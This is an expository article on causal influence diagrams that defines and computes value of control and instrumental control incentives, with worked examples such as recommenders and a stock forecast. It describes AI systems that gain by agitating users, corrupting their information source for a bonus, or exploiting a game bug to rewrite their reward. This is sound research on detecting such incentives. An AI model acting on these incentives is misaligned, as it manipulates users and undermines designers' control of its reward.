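# Value of control and the size of instrumental control incentives in causal influence diagrams

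## Causal influence diagrams, interventions and the question of how strong an incentive is

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what the agent can observe before deciding, what the decision affects, and which outcomes count towards the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where people drew them to improve their own decisions. AI safety researchers instead draw a machine learning system together with its surroundings and work out what the system would do if it were good at pursuing its objective. They often worry that it could gain by influencing something its designers would rather it left alone, such as a user's opinions or the mechanism that computes its reward.

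Suppose two content recommenders both earn utility from clicks. Some posts can agitate users, and agitated users click more, so both systems have an incentive to agitate them. An agitated user clicks five extra times in the first system and two extra times in the second. Both systems have the same diagram, so determining which has the stronger incentive, and by how much, requires numbers that the diagram does not contain. It also requires choosing what to measure, since several quantities could reasonably represent the strength of an incentive, and they can give different answers.

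### Nodes, policies and optimal value

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a CID as a directed acyclic graph (one where following the arrows never leads back to the same node) with three kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice. Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. All other nodes are chance nodes, which the paper calls structure nodes.

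Most arrows stand for causal influence, but arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses CIDs to study how to get an AI system to report what it knows, uses the same convention. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) gives an older, looser reading, in which causes are always relative to some set of decisions and a dependency that does not matter to the choice needs no causal explanation. Incentive calculations need the stricter reading, in which every arrow is causal except those into a decision.

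The smallest useful example, which Everitt and colleagues also use, has three nodes. The decision $D$ is whether a recommender shows a political post ($D=1$) or an apolitical one ($D=0$). The chance node $O$ is the user's state of opinion afterwards, here either agitated ($O=1$) or calm ($O=0$). The utility $U$ is the number of clicks. Arrows run $D \to O$, $O \to U$ and $D \to U$, so a post affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinion. No arrow enters $D$, so the recommender chooses without seeing anything about the user.

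A policy is a rule that picks a decision for every combination of observations, at random if need be. With nothing to observe, a policy in this example is just a choice of post, or a lottery between the two. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility, and that highest figure is the optimal value:

$$V^* = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U].$$

Where a diagram has several utility nodes, $U$ stands for their sum.

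### What the graph leaves out

Nothing described so far determines how many clicks anything is worth. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, distinguish the graph, which has only structure, from the model, which adds the possible values of each node and the probabilities that connect them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for causal models in general. The diagram shows which variables may enter which function, and the functions specify the quantities. The arrow $O \to U$ therefore allows clicks to depend on opinion, but it does not specify how strongly they do, or whether they do at all.

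Some papers, including the 2026 paper on latent knowledge, use "CID" for the graph and its probabilities together. In the 2021 usage, a CID is only the graph, and the version with numbers is called a structural causal influence model, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term SCIM, though the idea goes back to Philip Dawid's functional influence diagrams of 2002. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) places SCIMs in a line of work that starts with Koller and Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, which combined causal graphs with game theory.

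A SCIM gives every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own noise variable. The noise variables are independent of one another, and the SCIM specifies their probabilities. The agent supplies the decision's function, which is called the policy. With a policy, the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model, from which one can calculate the probability of any event.

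For the first recommender, let the noise $\varepsilon$ be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and let

$$O = D \cdot \varepsilon, \qquad U = 4 - D + 5 \cdot O.$$

A political post agitates six users in ten, and an apolitical post agitates none. An apolitical post brings 4 clicks. A political post loses one click because it is slightly less attractive in itself, but agitating a user adds five, so it brings $4 - 1 + 5 \times 0.6 = 6$ clicks on average. The optimal policy is to post political content, and $V^* = 6$.

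The second recommender has a 2 in place of the 5. A political post now brings $4 - 1 + 2 \times 0.6 = 4.2$ clicks, which is still more than 4, so the graph and the optimal policy are the same as before. Someone who watched only what the two systems posted could not tell them apart, even though the political post's advantage is 2 clicks in the first system and only 0.2 in the second.

The model uses functions, although a table of probabilities would be enough to compute $V^*$, because two different mechanisms can share one table. Suppose both kinds of post agitate exactly half of all users. Perhaps half of the users are agitated by temperament and the post makes no difference to anyone. Or perhaps half react to politics and the other half to its absence, so switching the post changes every user. An experiment that assigns posts at random and counts agitated users cannot distinguish these two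 cases. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, makes the point with a sprinkler and a lawn, and ties it to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The hierarchy distinguishes questions about association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if somebody steps in) and counterfactuals (what would have happened to this same user under another post). In general, only a model with functions can answer counterfactual questions.

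### Hard interventions, soft interventions and nested counterfactuals

To measure what a variable is worth to an agent, one changes the variable in the model and recomputes the utility. There is more than one way to change it.

A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value whatever its causes. One writes $do(O=1)$ for the intervention that makes the user agitated regardless of the post. In the model it deletes the function for $O$, puts the constant 1 in its place, and leaves every other function alone. If the first recommender goes on posting politics, its expected utility becomes

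$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid do(O=1),\, D=1] = 4 - 1 + 5 = 8.$$

It would do better to switch to an apolitical post, though. The post no longer influences the opinion, so a political post only loses one click, while an apolitical post brings $4 + 5 = 9$. An intervention can change which policy is optimal, so comparing optimal values requires finding the best policy again after each intervention. Skipping that step here would understate the optimal value by one click.

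A soft intervention replaces the rule for a variable with another rule that has the same inputs. For the opinion, that means any function $g(D, \varepsilon)$ with values 0 and 1. One candidate is $O = D$, under which every political post agitates:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid O = D,\, D=1] = 4 - 1 + 5 = 8.$$

The figure matches the one above, but here the arrow from post to opinion is still present, so switching to an apolitical post now calms the user and brings only 4. Constant functions count as rules, so every hard intervention is also a soft one. A soft intervention cannot give a variable new inputs. For example, if the user's mood that morning has no arrow into $O$, the new rule cannot depend on it. The value of control is the increase in optimal value from the best possible rule.

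Both kinds of intervention assume the agent has a power it does not have. A recommender can influence opinions only by choosing posts. The nested counterfactual includes only effects the decision can have, and isolates those that pass through one variable. Let $O_d$ be the opinion the user would have had if the recommender had shown post $d$. Then $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks when the recommender follows its actual policy but the opinion alone is set to $O_d$.

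The calculation has two steps. Take the first recommender under its optimal policy, $D=1$, and let $d$ be the apolitical post. First find the opinion under $d$, using the same noise: $O_0 = 0 \cdot \varepsilon = 0$, so the user is calm. Then carry that opinion back into the world where the post was political:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{O_0}] = 4 - 1 + 5 \times 0 = 3.$$

That is 3 clicks fewer than the original 6. Actually switching to the apolitical post would lose only 2 clicks, because the switch also regains the click that the political post loses directly. The nested version keeps the political post's direct effect and removes only its effect through opinion. For the second recommender, the same calculation also gives 3, but the starting point is 4.2, so the drop is 1.2. An instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinion is present when, under every optimal policy, some replacement of this kind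 changes expected utility.

Carey and colleagues explain the idea with a lecturer who has to decide whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online helps students revise but also lowers attendance. One can ask how the students would score in the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell as though it had gone online. No real class is in that position, just as no user sees a political post while holding the opinion that an apolitical one would have produced. In a thesis, Carey calls such quantities cross-world and warns that experiments cannot determine them without assumptions that no experiment could test. They can still be calculated in a SCIM, because whoever wrote its functions has already made those assumptions.

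### What a graph admits, and which observations it can lose

A graph admits an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it. (The 2020 paper uses "is compatible with" instead of "admits".) This property is deliberately weak, which lets Everitt and colleagues prove tests that use only the arrows. Their test for an instrumental control incentive, for example, is whether a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The tests are sound, meaning that when one rules an incentive out, no model with that graph has it. They are also complete, meaning that they rule out every incentive that can be ruled out from the arrows alone.

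The graph can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot confirm one. The path $D \to O \to U$ shows only that the recommender may have an incentive to influence opinion. If the 5 in its utility function were changed to 0, the path would remain in the graph, but opinion would no longer affect utility.

Some of the tests use a trimmed graph because some observations are useless whatever the numbers in the model are. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a fitness tracker that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve the user's fitness. Fitness depends on the intake and on physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It does observe a step count, which depends on activity, and a rough estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The step count is useful because it carries information about activity, but the distance estimate adds nothing to it.

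The general rule behind this verdict is d-separation, a way to read off a graph whether one node can carry information about another once certain nodes are known. It looks at every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known node in the middle of a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow B \to C$) closes the path. Where two arrows meet head to head ($A \to B \leftarrow C$) the rule turns round, and the path stays closed unless $B$ or something downstream of it is known. Two nodes are d-separated when every path between them is closed. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite, and its arrow can go, if

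$$X \perp U^D \mid (Pa^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where $Pa^D$ is the set of observations and $U^D$ the utility nodes downstream of the decision. In words, $X$ has nothing to add about the utility for an agent that knows its own decision and everything else it observes.

The path from the distance estimate to fitness through the step count and activity is closed, because the step count is known and sits in the middle of a chain. The path through the calorie decision is also closed, because that decision is known. The path from the step count back to activity and forward to fitness is open, because activity is an unobserved fork, so the step count stays.

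Removing all the nonrequisite arrows gives the minimal reduction of the graph. This never lowers the optimal value, because some optimal policy always uses only the requisite observations, as Everitt and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper. With two possible recommendations, ten levels of step count and ten of estimated distance, the reduction cuts the number of deterministic policies from $2^{100}$ to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The distance estimate can affect fitness only through the decision, so once its arrow is removed, control over the estimate has no value in any model with this graph. Control over the step count could have value, because a more accurate count would carry more information.

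The proofs that the tests are complete also show why the tests can't determine the size of an incentive. To prove that a graph with a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$ admits an instrumental control incentive, Everitt and colleagues build one model that has it. Every node on the path copies the node before it, so utility is 1 if the agent picks 1 and 0 if it picks 0. Multiplying or dividing that utility by a thousand leaves the proof valid, so a graph that admits an incentive admits one of practically any size.

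Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that working from structure alone lets an analyst draw firm conclusions without knowing the quantities, but does not help with "subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". Carey repeats this caveat in the 2024 thesis and adds that it was still an open question how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. Carey suggests that a proof might follow the known result that nodes which are not d-separated are dependent in almost every model. Even that proof would not show which of the two recommenders has the stronger incentive, because an incentive could be present in almost every model and negligible in most of them.

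### One decision, chosen optimally

All of these definitions make two assumptions. The first is that the model contains a single decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that this covers supervised learning and contextual bandits (systems that see a situation, act once and collect a reward), and also the choice of a policy for a longer task, if the whole policy is treated as a single decision made at the start. A recommender that shows a hundred posts in a row can fit the three-node graph if $D$ is the entire plan for what to show.

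When there are several decisions, the size of an incentive at one can depend on what is chosen at the others. In Carey's example, a lock opens on the digits 9 and 9, each digit is a separate decision, and opening the lock gives a utility of 1. The second digit determines whether the lock opens if the first is 9, but has no effect if the first is 8, so in that case there is no incentive to control it. For the graphical tests, Carey treats the other decisions as chance nodes, and an incentive that the test then rules out is absent under any policy. To measure the size of an incentive at one decision, one must first fix a policy for the others.

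The second assumption is that the agent is optimal. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict a system's behaviour without knowing how it works inside, by assuming only that it is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give the same reason for studying incentives in AI systems whose internal workings nobody fully understands. The assumption grows more reasonable as systems grow more capable, but it can still be false of a particular model. For example, a recommender that has never discovered that politics agitates people will keep posting recipes.

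An optimal agent's utility is an upper bound on a weaker agent's utility, since no policy beats $V^*$, but this does not carry over to differences in utility. Suppose the first recommender is stuck on apolitical posts and gets 4 clicks. If its users' opinions are fixed at agitated, it gets 9, a gain of 5. The optimal version of the same system starts from 6 and also ends at 9, so it gains only 3.

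## Computing the value of control under hard and soft interventions

The value of control for a variable is the gain in optimal value from setting that variable by the best rule. Decision analysts introduced it to advise human clients, for example on how much to spend on improving a product. AI safety researchers use the same calculation to find out which variables a system would gain from influencing if it could.

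### From influence diagrams to the wizard

In 1966 Ronald Howard defined the value of information as what a decision maker should pay to learn the value of a variable before deciding. Everitt and colleagues (2021) trace the matching idea for control to Ross Shachter. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) describes an algorithm that finds the optimal policy directly from the diagram, without first converting it into a decision tree. An analyst can use such an algorithm to solve a diagram before and after altering one node. Every version of the value of control compares two optimal values obtained in this way.

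*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013; originally a 1994 conference paper) revisits an example that James Matheson worked in 1990. A decision maker can send a landing craft to Mars or to Venus, and the mission has a 60% chance of success at either planet. Success is worth 50 at Mars and 100 at Venus, while failure is worth 10 at Mars and −10 at Venus. Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 10 = 56$. If the decision maker could guarantee success, Venus would bring 100, so control over the outcome is worth 44. Knowing the outcome in advance is worth only 8, because the decision maker could use it only to switch to Mars when the mission is going to fail, which raises the expected value to $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 10 = 64$.

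Ezawa got the 44 by calculating how much better off the decision maker would be after *observing* each outcome, and calling the largest of these gains the value of control. This method does not work in general. It works here because nothing in the example affects the chance of success, so observing that the mission will succeed is equivalent to making it succeed. When a variable has causes, observing it gives information about them that setting it does not. In a later journal version, *Evidence propagation and value of evidence on influence diagrams*, Ezawa renamed the observational figure the value of revelation and discussed how it relates to the value of control.

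In *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (2005), David and James Matheson treated observing and controlling as two kinds of intervention on a decision problem, and corrected the way analysts had computed the value of control. They also rated imperfect interventions by a "quality" between 0 and 1, because perfect control over a variable can be worth a great deal even when slightly imperfect control is worth little.

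AI safety researchers build on the definitions in Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (2010). They define the value of control as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control the distribution of a variable in the best possible way. To equate this price with the difference between two optimal values, they must assume that the decision maker cares about either the expected total or an exponential utility of the total. This assumption about risk attitude hardly matters for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the difference in expected utility is the quantity of interest anyway.

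The wizard must also change only the chosen variable and whatever follows from it. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. A model that simply turns wealth into a decision would overstate the value of that wish, because the wish also affects his happiness through his family's safety.

### The two formulas and how to compute them

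For a hard intervention, one looks for the best fixed value $x$ together with the best policy to go with it:

$$\text{VoD}(X) = \max_{\pi,\,x}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid do(X=x)] - V^*.$$

Shachter and Heckerman call this the value of do. For the value of control, the wizard chooses a rule $g$ instead of a single value:

$$\text{VoC}(X) = \max_{\pi,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_g] - V^*,$$

where $U_g$ is the utility when $g$ computes $X$ from its usual parents. Both formulas maximise over policies as well, because the agent knows about the intervention and adapts to it. Everitt and colleagues called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive" in 2019, and went back to the older name in 2021.

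The computation has three stages:

1. Solve the model as it stands and record $V^*$.
2. For each value $x$, replace the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and find the best policy. The highest expected utility, minus $V^*$, is the value of do.
3. Repeat this for each rule $g$. The highest expected utility, minus $V^*$, is the value of control.

Without any intervention on the user's opinion, the optimal values of the two content recommenders are 6 and 4.2 clicks. If an intervention keeps users calm, the best either system can do is show an apolitical post, which gets 4 clicks. If it keeps them agitated, an apolitical post gets 9 clicks in the first system and 6 in the second. The value of do is therefore $9 - 6 = 3$ for the first recommender and $6 - 4.2 = 1.8$ for the second. The value of control also allows for agitating only the users who see political posts, or only those who don't.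 Neither rule does better than agitating everyone, so the value of control is also 3 and 1.8.

The third stage is the expensive one. A rule has to specify a value of $X$ for every combination of values its parents can take, so the number of rules is

$$|X|^{m},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of values of $X$ and $m$ is the number of parent settings. With ten values and one parent that also has ten values, there are ten hard interventions to try and ten billion rules. A second parent with ten values raises the number of rules to $10^{100}$. Shachter and Heckerman warn about this exponential growth.

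The 2021 definition also allows rules that use $X$'s noise variable, but there is no need to search through them. Under any fixed policy, the expected utility of such a rule is the average of its expected utilities at each value of the noise. At least one value gives an expected utility no lower than this average, and fixing the noise at that value gives a rule that uses only the parents.

One can often avoid listing the rules. Under a fixed policy, the choice of $X$ at one parent setting has no effect on what happens at another, so one can pick the best value separately at each setting. With ten values and a hundred settings, one compares a thousand expected utilities per policy instead of $10^{100}$ rules. Repeating this for every policy and keeping the best result works well when the agent has few policies. PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams, can do the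 solving.

The rule and the policy have to be optimized together. Improving the rule for a fixed policy, then the policy for the new rule, and repeating until nothing changes can stop short of the best pair. If a signal never varies, the best policy ignores it, and if the policy ignores the signal, no new rule for the signal helps.

The model's functions must describe what causes what as well as predict correctly. Suppose every political post agitates its reader, so that $O = D$. Then $U = 4 - D + 5 \cdot O$ and $U = 4 + 4 \cdot D$ predict the same clicks under every policy, with an optimal value of 8. The wizard can raise the first to 9 by agitating people who see an apolitical post, but can gain nothing in the second, because there $U$ does not depend on $O$. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in an appendix. They point out that both versions count as causal under the weaker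 definition that Heckerman and Shachter used in the 1990s, even though only one gives the right value of control. Shachter and Heckerman avoid this problem by adding an explicit intervention node to each variable they want to control, which requires the modeller to specify what would happen under an intervention.

### A forecast that is worth improving but not worth fixing

The two values were equal for the recommenders, but they can also have opposite signs. Adding numbers to an example from Shachter and Heckerman shows this. A shop sees a forecast of demand, then chooses its stock before it knows the actual demand. Demand is high or low with equal probability, and the forecast is right 80% of the time. The shop earns 1 if its stock matches demand and 0 if it doesn't. In the graph, arrows run from demand to the forecast, from the forecast to the stock decision, and from both demand and stock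 to profit.

The forecast has two possible values and its one parent has two settings, so there are $2^2 = 4$ rules.

| Rule for the forecast | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original (right 80% of the time) | Follow the forecast | 0.8 |
| Always "high" | Any | 0.5 |
| Always "low" | Any | 0.5 |
| Always right | Follow the forecast | 1.0 |
| Always wrong | Do the opposite | 1.0 |

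The value of do is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$ and the value of control is $1.0 - 0.8 = +0.2$. Fixing the forecast at "high" destroys its information about demand, which was worth 0.3 to the shop, and leaves demand itself unchanged. A soft intervention can make the forecast follow demand more closely. The best soft interventions let the shop infer demand with certainty, so the value of control equals what the shop would gain from seeing demand directly. Making the forecast always wrong achieves the same value, provided the shop knows to assume the opposite of what it predicts.

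The value of control is never negative, because a soft intervention can keep the original rule for $X$, which gives a gain of zero. A hard intervention must set $X$ to a constant. When the original rule is not constant, as with the forecast, even the best constant can leave the agent worse off, so the value of do can be negative. It can never exceed the value of control, because every constant is also a rule that a soft intervention can choose.

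Published accounts nevertheless give the value of do as zero in cases like this one, including Shachter and Heckerman's forecast and the step count in Everitt and colleagues' 2019 fitness tracker example. Zero is right if the agent may decline the intervention. In Shachter and Heckerman's framework, every hard intervention comes with an "idle" option that leaves the variable alone, and the shop would take that option rather than lose 0.3. The signed figure is better for measuring how much the agent would lose if a variable were frozen, because rounding every loss up to zero hides how much the agent was relying on the variable.

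The value of revelation is 0, because if the shop learns that the forecast is "high", it stocks up and is right 80% of the time, which is no better than its average. The three measures are therefore −0.3, 0 and +0.2 for the same variable in the same model.

The choice of variable matters too. Shachter and Heckerman suggest that one really wants to change the *quality* of the forecast, which they draw as a separate node with an arrow into the forecast. If quality can be ordinary (right 80% of the time) or perfect, setting it to perfect is a hard intervention with a value of do of +0.2. An analyst who computes only hard interventions will therefore find the incentive to improve the forecast only if quality has its own node.

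### When the two values are equal

Shachter and Heckerman prove that the value of do equals the value of control in two situations. In the first, $X$ has no parents, so a rule for setting it has no inputs and is just a constant. In the second, $X$ d-separates its parents from the utility, so anyone who knows $X$ learns nothing more about the utility from its parents. The best value of $X$ is then the same at every parent setting, so the best rule is a constant, which is a hard intervention. In this second situation the value of revelation also equals these two, because observing $X$ reveals nothing relevant about its causes.

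Their example is a disease in which exposure leads to infection and infection affects health. Once we know whether a person is infected, exposure gives no further information about health, so all three measures agree for infection. They can differ for the forecast, because demand affects profit both directly and through the forecast. Shachter and Heckerman mostly consider models in which the agent observes nothing before it decides. For models with observations, they recommend filling in the policy before checking for d-separation, since a decision that responds to $X$ or to its parents can open new paths.

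The condition is sufficient for equality but not necessary. In the recommender model, the parent of opinion is the post, which also affects clicks directly, so the theorem does not apply. The two values were still equal because the best rule was to agitate everyone.

Shachter and Heckerman use income tax as an example of a variable for which all three measures differ. Income determines the tax, and both determine disposable income. Being able to choose to pay no tax is good news, but learning that one will pay no tax is probably bad news, because it suggests one has lost one's job. The value of control would come from choosing a tax rate, or more generally a tax for each level of income.

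Setting a variable to a value can affect expected utility differently from learning that it has that value. Suppose a person earns 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, and pays 30% in tax. Expected disposable income is $0.9 \times 70 = 63$. Setting the tax to zero raises it to 90, a gain of 27. Learning that the tax is zero implies that the person has no income, so expected disposable income falls to zero, a loss of 63. The best tax to learn is 30, because it implies that the person has a job and will keep 70, so the value of revelation is $70 - 63 = 7$.

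With these numbers, however, the value of control is also 27. If more disposable income is always better, the lowest tax is best at every income, so the best rule is a constant even though the d-separation condition fails. The value of control is higher than the value of do only if the best tax depends on income. For example, suppose a finance minister scores a point for each household left with exactly 70. The minister scores 0.9 on average under the existing tax, and no single tax for everyone raises that score. A rule that takes 30 from those who earn 100 and pays 70 to those who earn nothing raises it to 1, so the value of do is 0 and the value of control is 0.1.

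### A fire alarm and a third quantity

Some textbooks compute the value of control in a way that matches neither formula. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses a model of a fire alarm. An agent may receive a report that people are leaving a building. It can check for smoke, which lowers its utility by 20, before deciding whether to call the fire department. The agent's optimal expected utility is −22.6.

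When Poole and Mackworth let the agent decide whether there is smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, the optimal value falls to −23.2. This is a hard intervention with a value of do of −0.6. Smoke that the agent makes or prevents itself is no longer a sign of fire, so the value falls for the same reason as with the forecast. If the agent instead sees whether there is a fire before it chooses the smoke, the optimal value is −2.0, a gain of 20.6 over having no control of the smoke.

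Most of that gain comes from observing the fire rather than from controlling the smoke, and Poole and Mackworth explain it the same way. They turn the controlled variable into a decision and require the agent to remember at each later decision whatever it saw at an earlier one. An agent that sees the fire when it chooses the smoke therefore still knows about the fire when it decides whether to call, so it can ignore the smoke and call if there is a fire and not otherwise.

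Under Shachter and Heckerman's definition, the rule for smoke may depend on the fire, but the agent gains no new observations. To learn anything from the smoke, it still has to pay 20 and look. The best rule produces smoke exactly when there is a fire. In the textbook's network a fire has probability 0.01, a call costs 200 and a fire without a call costs 5,000. A report arrives in about 65% of fires and about 2.2% of the time when there is no fire. Even with perfectly reliable smoke, the agent should check only after a report, because checking every time would cost more than it saved. The average costs are then:

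- 0.56 for checking after a report,
- 1.30 for calls when the smoke shows that there is a fire,
- 17.58 for fires that nobody reports.

The optimal value is −19.4, so the value of control is 3.2. Depending on the convention, the same variable in the same model therefore has a value of −0.6, 3.2 or 20.6. Using 20.6 to measure how much the agent would like to influence smoke gives an overestimate by a factor of more than six, since the agent's real problem is that it cannot see the fire.

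Their other example separates the effect of information from the effect of control more cleanly. Somebody may have tampered with the alarm, and one might want to know whether to post security guards. The optimal value is −20.7 when the agent controls tampering and both later decisions take this into account. It is −20.9 if the agent merely observes tampering before both decisions. Information alone would therefore provide 1.7 of the total gain of 1.9 over the original model, and control adds only 0.2. When a program computes the value of control by turning a variable into a decision, a good check is to give the agent the same new observations without the control, solve the model again and subtract the result from the optimal value with control.

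Poole and Mackworth note that their version is never negative if the agent making the new decision sees all the variable's original parents, but can be negative otherwise. As with soft interventions, this is because an agent that sees all of them can reproduce the original behaviour or improve on it, while an agent that sees none of them can only choose a constant.

### What the graph can rule out

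These calculations are unnecessary for a variable that cannot affect the utility. Shachter knew in 1986 that a variable has no value of control unless a directed path leads from it to a utility node. In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues refined this condition by showing that a graph admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when such a path remains in the minimal reduction (the graph without the arrows from useless observations).

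The reduction matters when the only path from a variable to the utility runs through a useless observation. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass. He could benefit from controlling the weather, which affects the grass, and from making the weather forecast more accurate. Control over the newspaper is worth nothing to him, because the newspaper could affect the grass only through his decision, and a sensible decision ignores the newspaper.

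To prove that the test never misses a valuable variable, suppose the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to the utility, and let the wizard install any rule $g$.

1. The rule $g$ has the same inputs as the old one, so the graph has not changed, and neither has the list of useful observations. Some optimal policy for the changed model therefore uses only those observations.
2. Under that policy, $X$ has no route to the utility, so the agent would get the same expected utility with the old rule.
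3. The agent could have followed that policy in the original model all along. Its optimal value there was already at least as high, and the wizard has added nothing.

The definition restricts the wizard to the existing parents of $X$ because new arrows into $X$ might make a useless observation informative, and the first step would then fail.

The other direction requires a model with positive value of control for every graph that passes the test. Everitt and colleagues construct these models in the 2019 paper by considering two cases. If the path from $X$ to the utility avoids the decision, they make $X$ a fair coin and let each later node copy the one before it. Expected utility is then 0.5, and setting $X$ to 1 raises it to 1. If the path runs through the decision, they make the agent guess the result of a hidden coin flip, with a utility of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the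 original model, $X$ stays at 0 and the agent lacks the clue it needs, so its expected utility is 0. An intervention that restores the clue raises this to 1.

The two cases correspond to two reasons for wanting control. Everitt and colleagues call it *direct control* when the path avoids the decision, and *control for information* when the path runs through the decision and the intervention helps the agent choose better. In the fitness tracker example, control over the user's physical activity is direct control, since activity improves fitness whatever calorie intake the system recommends. Control over the step count or the tracker's firmware is control for information. Every variable with positive value of control fits at least one of these categories.

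Control for information differs from the value of information, however. If the system already knows exactly how the firmware works, finding out who designed it is of no use, but a more skilled designer would have produced a better tracker. The designer's skill therefore has value of control but no value of information. Dirty gym clothes are the opposite case. The system could benefit from observing them because they are evidence of exercise, but making them dirty by some other means would not make anybody fitter.

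Some variables offer both kinds of control, and then only the numbers show which one the agent would use. Suppose a supplier pays the shop a bonus $b$ whenever the forecast says "high". The forecast now affects profit directly as well as through the stock decision. The original optimal value becomes $0.8 + 0.5b$, because the forecast says "high" half the time. A perfectly accurate forecast brings $1 + 0.5b$, and a forecast fixed at "high" brings $0.5 + b$. The gains over the original model are 0.2 and $0.5b - 0.3$, so

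$$\text{VoC} = \max(0.2,\; 0.5b - 0.3).$$

If the bonus is below 1, the shop would have the wizard make the forecast accurate. If it is above 1, the shop would rather fix the forecast at "high", collect the bonus every time and choose its stock blindly. With a bonus of 2, for example, fixing the forecast is worth 0.7. The graph is the same for every positive bonus, so it doesn't show whether the agent would want to improve its source of information or corrupt it.

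The test also doesn't require that the agent's decision be able to affect $X$. Carey and colleagues object that, by this standard, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could cause that. The figures for the recommenders likewise overstate what the systems can do. The first recommender's 9 clicks require an agitated user who has just seen an apolitical post, but in that model apolitical posts never agitate anyone. To measure the influence a system actually has, we need the instrumental control incentive, which counts only effects that start from the agent's own decision.

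## Testing for an instrumental control incentive, and why it differs from value of control

Suppose the chess program in Carey and colleagues' example scores 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and its opponent never resigns. At its best, the program wins 60% of its games. If it could make the opponent resign on the first move, it would always score 1, so control over the resignation is worth 0.4. Against a stronger opponent, whom the program beats 10% of the time, the same control is worth 0.9. Neither number helps predict what the program will play, because no move makes the opponent resign. The program's moves can, however, affect whether it captures the opponent's queen.

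Everitt and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2019. They remark that we may wish gravity were weaker, but there is little we can do about it. They also argue that variables that seem out of reach can still matter, because a model only approximates reality. For example, the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code, and an agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward. A model of the game as its designers intended it would omit that possibility.

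### From "intervention incentive" to "instrumental control incentive"

The 2019 term "intervention incentive" meant a positive value of control. In 2020, Carey and colleagues introduced a narrower concept, the "control incentive", which requires both that the agent's decision can affect the variable and that the variable affects utility. Despite the similar names, a positive value of control therefore doesn't imply a control incentive.

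Everitt and colleagues renamed the narrower concept an instrumental control incentive (ICI) in 2021, because controlling the variable is a means of achieving utility. The name also links it to the "instrumental goals" that Omohundro and Bostrom expect advanced AI systems to have, such as acquiring resources. A mere side effect of the optimal policy does not count as an ICI.

### The definition, piece by piece

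In the 2021 definition, a model with a single decision has an ICI on a variable $X$ in the decision context $pa^D$ if, for all optimal policies $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D].$$

The right side is the expected utility of an optimal agent that has made the observations $pa^D$. The left side is the expected utility of the same agent with the same observations, except that $X$ takes the value it would have had under the decision $d$.

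In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues explain the left side by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. For the first recommender, let $D_1$ be the copy that affects clicks directly and $D_2$ the copy that affects the user's opinion. Expected clicks are then

$$4 - D_1 + 3 \cdot D_2,$$

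because a political post loses one click directly and agitates six users in ten, each of whom clicks five extra times. There is an ICI on opinion because $D_2$ makes a difference, here of 3 clicks. If the agent could instead set the opinion to anything it liked, the test would turn back into value of control.

The condition on $pa^D$ matters when the agent observes something. Suppose the recommender can tell in advance which users political posts would agitate. With a susceptible user, a political post brings 8 clicks and an apolitical one brings 4, so the recommender shows the political post. If it did so but the user had the opinion an apolitical post would have produced, the political post would bring only 3 clicks, so there is an ICI in this context. The other users stay calm whatever they see, so there is no ICI in theirs.

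The incentive must also be present under *all* optimal policies. Suppose the original recommender, which cannot tell users apart, can also post a quiz that brings 6 clicks whatever the user's opinion, making it as good as a political post. A recommender that always posts the quiz gets the same utility whatever happens to opinion, so there is no ICI, even though posting politics is still optimal and still agitates people. If the quiz brought 5.9 clicks, politics would be the only optimal choice and the ICI would return, so a difference of a tenth of a click can change the result of a yes-or-no test.

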